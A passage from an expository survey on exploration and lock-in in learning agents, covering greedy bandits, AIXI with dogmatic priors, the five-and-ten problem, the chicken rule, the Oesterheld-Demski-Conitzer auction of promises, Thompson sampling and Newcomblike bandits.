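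In the safe-and-risky example, a much weaker belief in hell is enough to keep the agent on the safe action. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to going to hell after a risky try, and otherwise knows that the risky action averages 0.7. Switching to the risky action is then worth 0.7(1 − q), which is below the safe action's 0.5 whenever q is above 2/7, or about 29%. One risky try followed by one safe choice would show whether the risky action leads to hell, but hell is permanent, so the agent could not use the information if it did.

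Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI get stuck on any bandit action with a positive expected reward. When predicting a sequence of bits, the agent can get stuck with a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. It learns the value of the policy it follows, but generally not of actions it doesn't take. The result applies to Bayesian learners quite broadly, with exceptions such as an agent that cares only about its next reward. That agent does learn to predict the bits, because the prospect of low rewards later can't deter it. Leike and Hutter consider their priors unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's weighted average of those environments.

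*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies the same pattern in beliefs about causes. It defines a steady state as one in which an agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and the results leave those beliefs unchanged. In the paper's example, an imaginary tribe prays before dawn every day because it believes that the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe expects a utility of 9 from a day with prayer and 0 from a day without. The sun rises every morning, as both the tribe's theory and the true one predict, so the tribe keeps praying, although one morning without prayer would correct its belief.

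In another of their examples, the mistake is corrected because it makes an action look too good. A colonial governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. People start breeding cobras to collect the money, some snakes escape, and the utility is −5. The governor cannot explain this result with his theory, so he changes his mind and withdraws the bounty. Like a greedy learner that overestimates an action, he tests his belief by acting on it.

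Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent's beliefs always reach a steady state when outcomes involve no chance and its initial set of possible models includes the true one. This is because each change of belief rules out at least one of finitely many models. With random outcomes, the agent may never settle. Suppose actions R and L each succeed 50% of the time, but the agent considers two theories. In one, R succeeds 75% of the time and L 50%, and in the other these rates are reversed. Whichever action the agent prefers succeeds less often than it expected, which supports the other theory, so it switches back and forth forever.

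They also consider an agent that suspects its theories are incomplete. It assigns each action some chance of producing a surprise and values being surprised, so it may try an action that looks bad under its theories, but mainly when the familiar options are poor. Similarly, AIXI with a dogmatic prior departs from its policy only when it expects very little reward from following it. Neither agent has much protection against settling on an inferior action that yields a fairly high reward, such as the safe action.

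| | Source of the low value | Belief | Repeated choice | Reasons about its own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy learner | Bad luck or starting value | False | Yes | No |
| AIXI with a dogmatic prior | Prior | False, unless hell is real | Yes | No |
| Praying tribe | Mistaken causal theory | False | Yes | No |
| Agent with a market | One trader's initial wealth | False | Yes | Yes |
| Proof-searching agent | Its own decision rule | True, but misused | No | Yes |

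### Forced exploration and the chicken rule

Epsilon-greedy exploration carries over directly to the agent with a market. If the agent explores, the dominant trader's contracts on the 10 sometimes fall due, so the trader cannot keep the price down forever. Garrabrant reports that such an agent eventually takes the 10 in all but a small proportion of rounds, set by epsilon. But Garrabrant warns that taking a bad action even with probability epsilon could be disastrous for an agent that makes many different decisions.

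The corresponding fix for proof-searching agents is the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it proves it will not take. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, another forum post, checks for such proofs first. Suppose its formal system proved the spurious sentence that taking the 10 pays 0. Since the system can also prove that taking the 10 pays 10, it could then prove that the agent does not take the 10. The agent would find this proof and take the 10, so the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove the spurious sentence.

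Unlike epsilon-greedy, the chicken rule doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The agent never has to act on the rule, because the rule prevents the proofs that would trigger it. But the agent needs a halting oracle to confirm that no such proof exists.

*Embedded Agency* suggests a similar rule for agents that use probabilities, under which an agent that is too sure what it will do takes a different action. Exploration helps such an agent only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it can treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and not apply what it learns in them to other rounds.

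A simple bandit learner does not have this problem. Robbins proposed departing from the greedy rule at scheduled times, and it doesn't matter whether the learner knows the schedule, because rewards from scheduled tries go into the same average as any others. But the problem appears in the safe-and-risky example if a light comes on whenever the learner is about to explore and the learner keeps separate estimates for rounds with the light on and off. With the light on, its estimate for the risky action settles at 0.7. With the light off, the estimate is still 0.33 because of early bad luck, so the learner never takes the risky action in those rounds and stays locked in, even though it has the data to correct the estimate.

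An agent that knows its own program may be able to work out when it will explore, even without a light to signal it. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* includes this difficulty in its test by giving the agent an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. If the agent ignores the observation, every action has a positive probability and the agent can calculate each action's expected payoff, but it loses any other information the observation might contain. If it uses the observation and finds that it is not about to explore, some actions have a probability of zero, and their expected payoffs are again undefined (0/0).

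### An auction of promises

Optimistic learners try any option that might turn out to be good. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar principle to agents with limited computing power, including agents whose surroundings contain copies or predictions of them. The agent faces a series of decision problems. In each one, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will receive, between 0 and 1, using a list of hypotheses that each pair a recommended option with a promised reward. The theory does not define the reward an untaken option would have given.

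In this theory, a rational agent must meet two criteria. The first, no overestimation, requires that its estimates not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. An agent could meet this criterion by always estimating 0, so the theory adds a second, coverage. If a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards from these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

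Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet both criteria by holding an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

In round n, the allowance for hypothesis number i can be 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even one that has lost all its money will be able to bid again. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, and the agent's total overestimation can never exceed the total allowance paid so far. After 1,000 rounds that total is about 12, so the agent has overestimated its reward by at most about 0.012 per round on average.

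The allowance does a similar job to the growing bonus in UCB1. A hypothesis that always breaks its promises loses money each time it wins, so it wins less and less often, but it never disappears for good. Its total allowance grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and so does the number of times UCB1 tries an action that always fails.

Their Theorem 3 covers the five-and-ten problem when the agent faces it repeatedly. Suppose that some option guarantees at least a certain reward in each round, and that an efficient program can identify both the option and the amount. Then, by the theorem, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average guaranteed amount. If taking the 5 gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the 10 gives 1, the guaranteed amount is 1. The agent's average reward must therefore approach 1, which is possible only if it takes the 5 in a share of rounds that shrinks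 to zero. It learns to take the 10 without making any random choices.

The proof considers a hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises a reward of 1. Every test of this hypothesis yields the promised reward, so the agent never has grounds to reject it and can estimate less than 1 only finitely many times. Because the agent must not overestimate in the long run, its rewards must also average 1.

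For example, suppose that in the auction the first hypothesis on the list recommends the 5 and promises 0.5, while the second recommends the 10 and promises 1. Neither has any money at first, so they tie, and the first wins the tie. After one round, the first can afford to bid 0.5, and it keeps winning for a while. After four rounds, the second has saved 0.52 from its allowance, so it wins round five, pays 0.52 and receives 1. From then on it can afford to bid 1 every time, and the agent always takes the 10. But if this hypothesis were fifth on the list, and none of those before it recommended the 10, it would need about 150,000 rounds to save enough.

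The agent avoids spurious counterfactuals because a hypothesis promises a reward only for the option it recommends. No hypothesis can gain by claiming that the 10 gives a reward of 0. A wealthy hypothesis could keep the agent on the 5 only by bidding 1 for an option that gives 0.5, and it would lose 0.5 every time it won. Garrabrant's dominant trader, by contrast, lost nothing on its false price.

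This agent can also solve the safe-and-risky example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it learns to earn at least the expected reward of a random option if an efficient program can calculate that expected reward. A hypothesis that recommends the risky action and promises 0.69 may lose its money in a few unlucky tests, but its allowance lets it bid again, and over many tests it earns more than it promised.

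The theory's guarantees concern the long run, so they don't cover an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem only once. The agent considers only its reward in the current round, so the theory does not address actions with delayed effects. The agent also needs somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it tests.

### Thompson sampling in general environments

Thompson sampling can overcome a dogmatic prior that would trap AIXI. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a learner with a countable list of possible environments. The learner draws one environment from its beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the discounted future reward, and then draws again. If the true environment has a positive prior probability, the expected gap between the learner's value and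 the best possible value shrinks to zero.

Suppose the learner assigns 99% probability to a world where the risky action leads to hell, and 1% to a harmless world where that action's reward averages 0.7. Rewards from the safe action do not change these probabilities, so the learner samples the harmless world about once in 100 draws and then tries the risky action, which AIXI would never do. If the world is harmless, the first success with the risky action rules out hell.

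If hell is real, however, the learner ends up there. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their result gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, because once it is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad and each counts as optimal. An agent that meets their standard even has to explore every trap, in case one contains something valuable. To prove that regret grows more slowly than time, they therefore have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

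Exploration can also lose more reward than lock-in when every mistake is reversible. In another of their examples, a familiar action always gives a reward slightly below 1, exactly one of n other actions gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other actions before it finds the best one. With 100 other actions and a reward of 0.99 for the familiar one, it loses about 50 in reward over 100 rounds, while an agent that never leaves the familiar action loses 1.

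These results offer less help with the five-and-ten problem. The learner's list must include the true environment, but *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than it and cannot hold an exact model of it. Thompson sampling also never draws a possibility to which the agent gives zero probability. An agent that has proved that taking the 10 pays 0 would therefore never draw a world in which it takes the 10 and gets 10 dollars.

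### When others predict the agent

When others predict an agent's behaviour, an action tried as exploration may have a different result from the same action as a settled choice. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Stealing as a rare random act might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer may not foresee it. If stealing were a settled habit, the applicant would look untrustworthy and might not get the job.

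Garrabrant gives a version of the five-and-ten problem with the same difficulty. The agent gets a reward for taking the 10, but a much larger one if a predictor predicts that it will take the 5. The predictor has only the agent's information and cannot tell when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever action the agent explores. Exploration therefore always makes the 10 look better, and the agent learns to take the 10 almost always and misses the larger reward.

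*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) shows that ordinary value-based learners have the same problem. It studies a bandit based on Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a predictor sets the payoffs before the agent chooses. Action A pays 10 if the predictor expects A and 0 if it expects B. Action B always pays 5 more than A, so it pays 15 if the predictor expects A and 5 if it expects B. The predictor knows how likely the agent is to take each action, but not which one it will take in a given round. An agent that always takes A therefore gets 10 per round, and one that always takes B gets 5.

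A learner that usually takes A and occasionally explores B nearly always gets a reward of 15 for B. Its estimate for B rises above its estimate for A, and it switches to B. The predictor then predicts B, so B gives a reward of 5 and exploratory tries of A usually give 0, which leaves the learner no reason to switch back. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner that explores forever and has accurate estimates in the limit can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning that every action it takes is the best one given that policy. In this bandit, always taking B is the only such policy.

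Exploration has led this learner to a reward of 5 instead of 10. A greedy learner that starts with estimates of 10 for A and 5 for B would never try B and would keep getting 10. Its estimate for B is correct if it always chooses B, although a single try would give a reward of 15. If the learner doesn't explore forever, Bell and colleagues can prove only a weaker condition, which is satisfied by any policy that always takes the same action, including A.

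They think such situations will be common when machines deal with people. Suppose a trial has a self-driving car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers do not know which style it is using, and the trial may show that careful driving is better overall. But if a whole fleet drives carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front, and journeys take longer than the trial suggested.

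Regret can also be misleading here, because it depends on what untaken actions would have paid. In a problem from Oesterheld and colleagues, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. Always taking the first option earns 0.75 per round but gives a regret of 0.25, since the second would have paid 1, while always taking the second earns 0.25 and gives no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a rational agent must randomise to minimise regret.

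Their own agent learns to take A in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor always foresees the actual choice, even when the agent is only testing an action. A hypothesis that recommends A and promises a reward of 10 is then right every time, while one that recommends B and promises 15 receives 5 and loses its money. If the predictor cannot foresee the tests, an occasional test of B can yield 15, so B again looks better than it would be if the agent always chose it.
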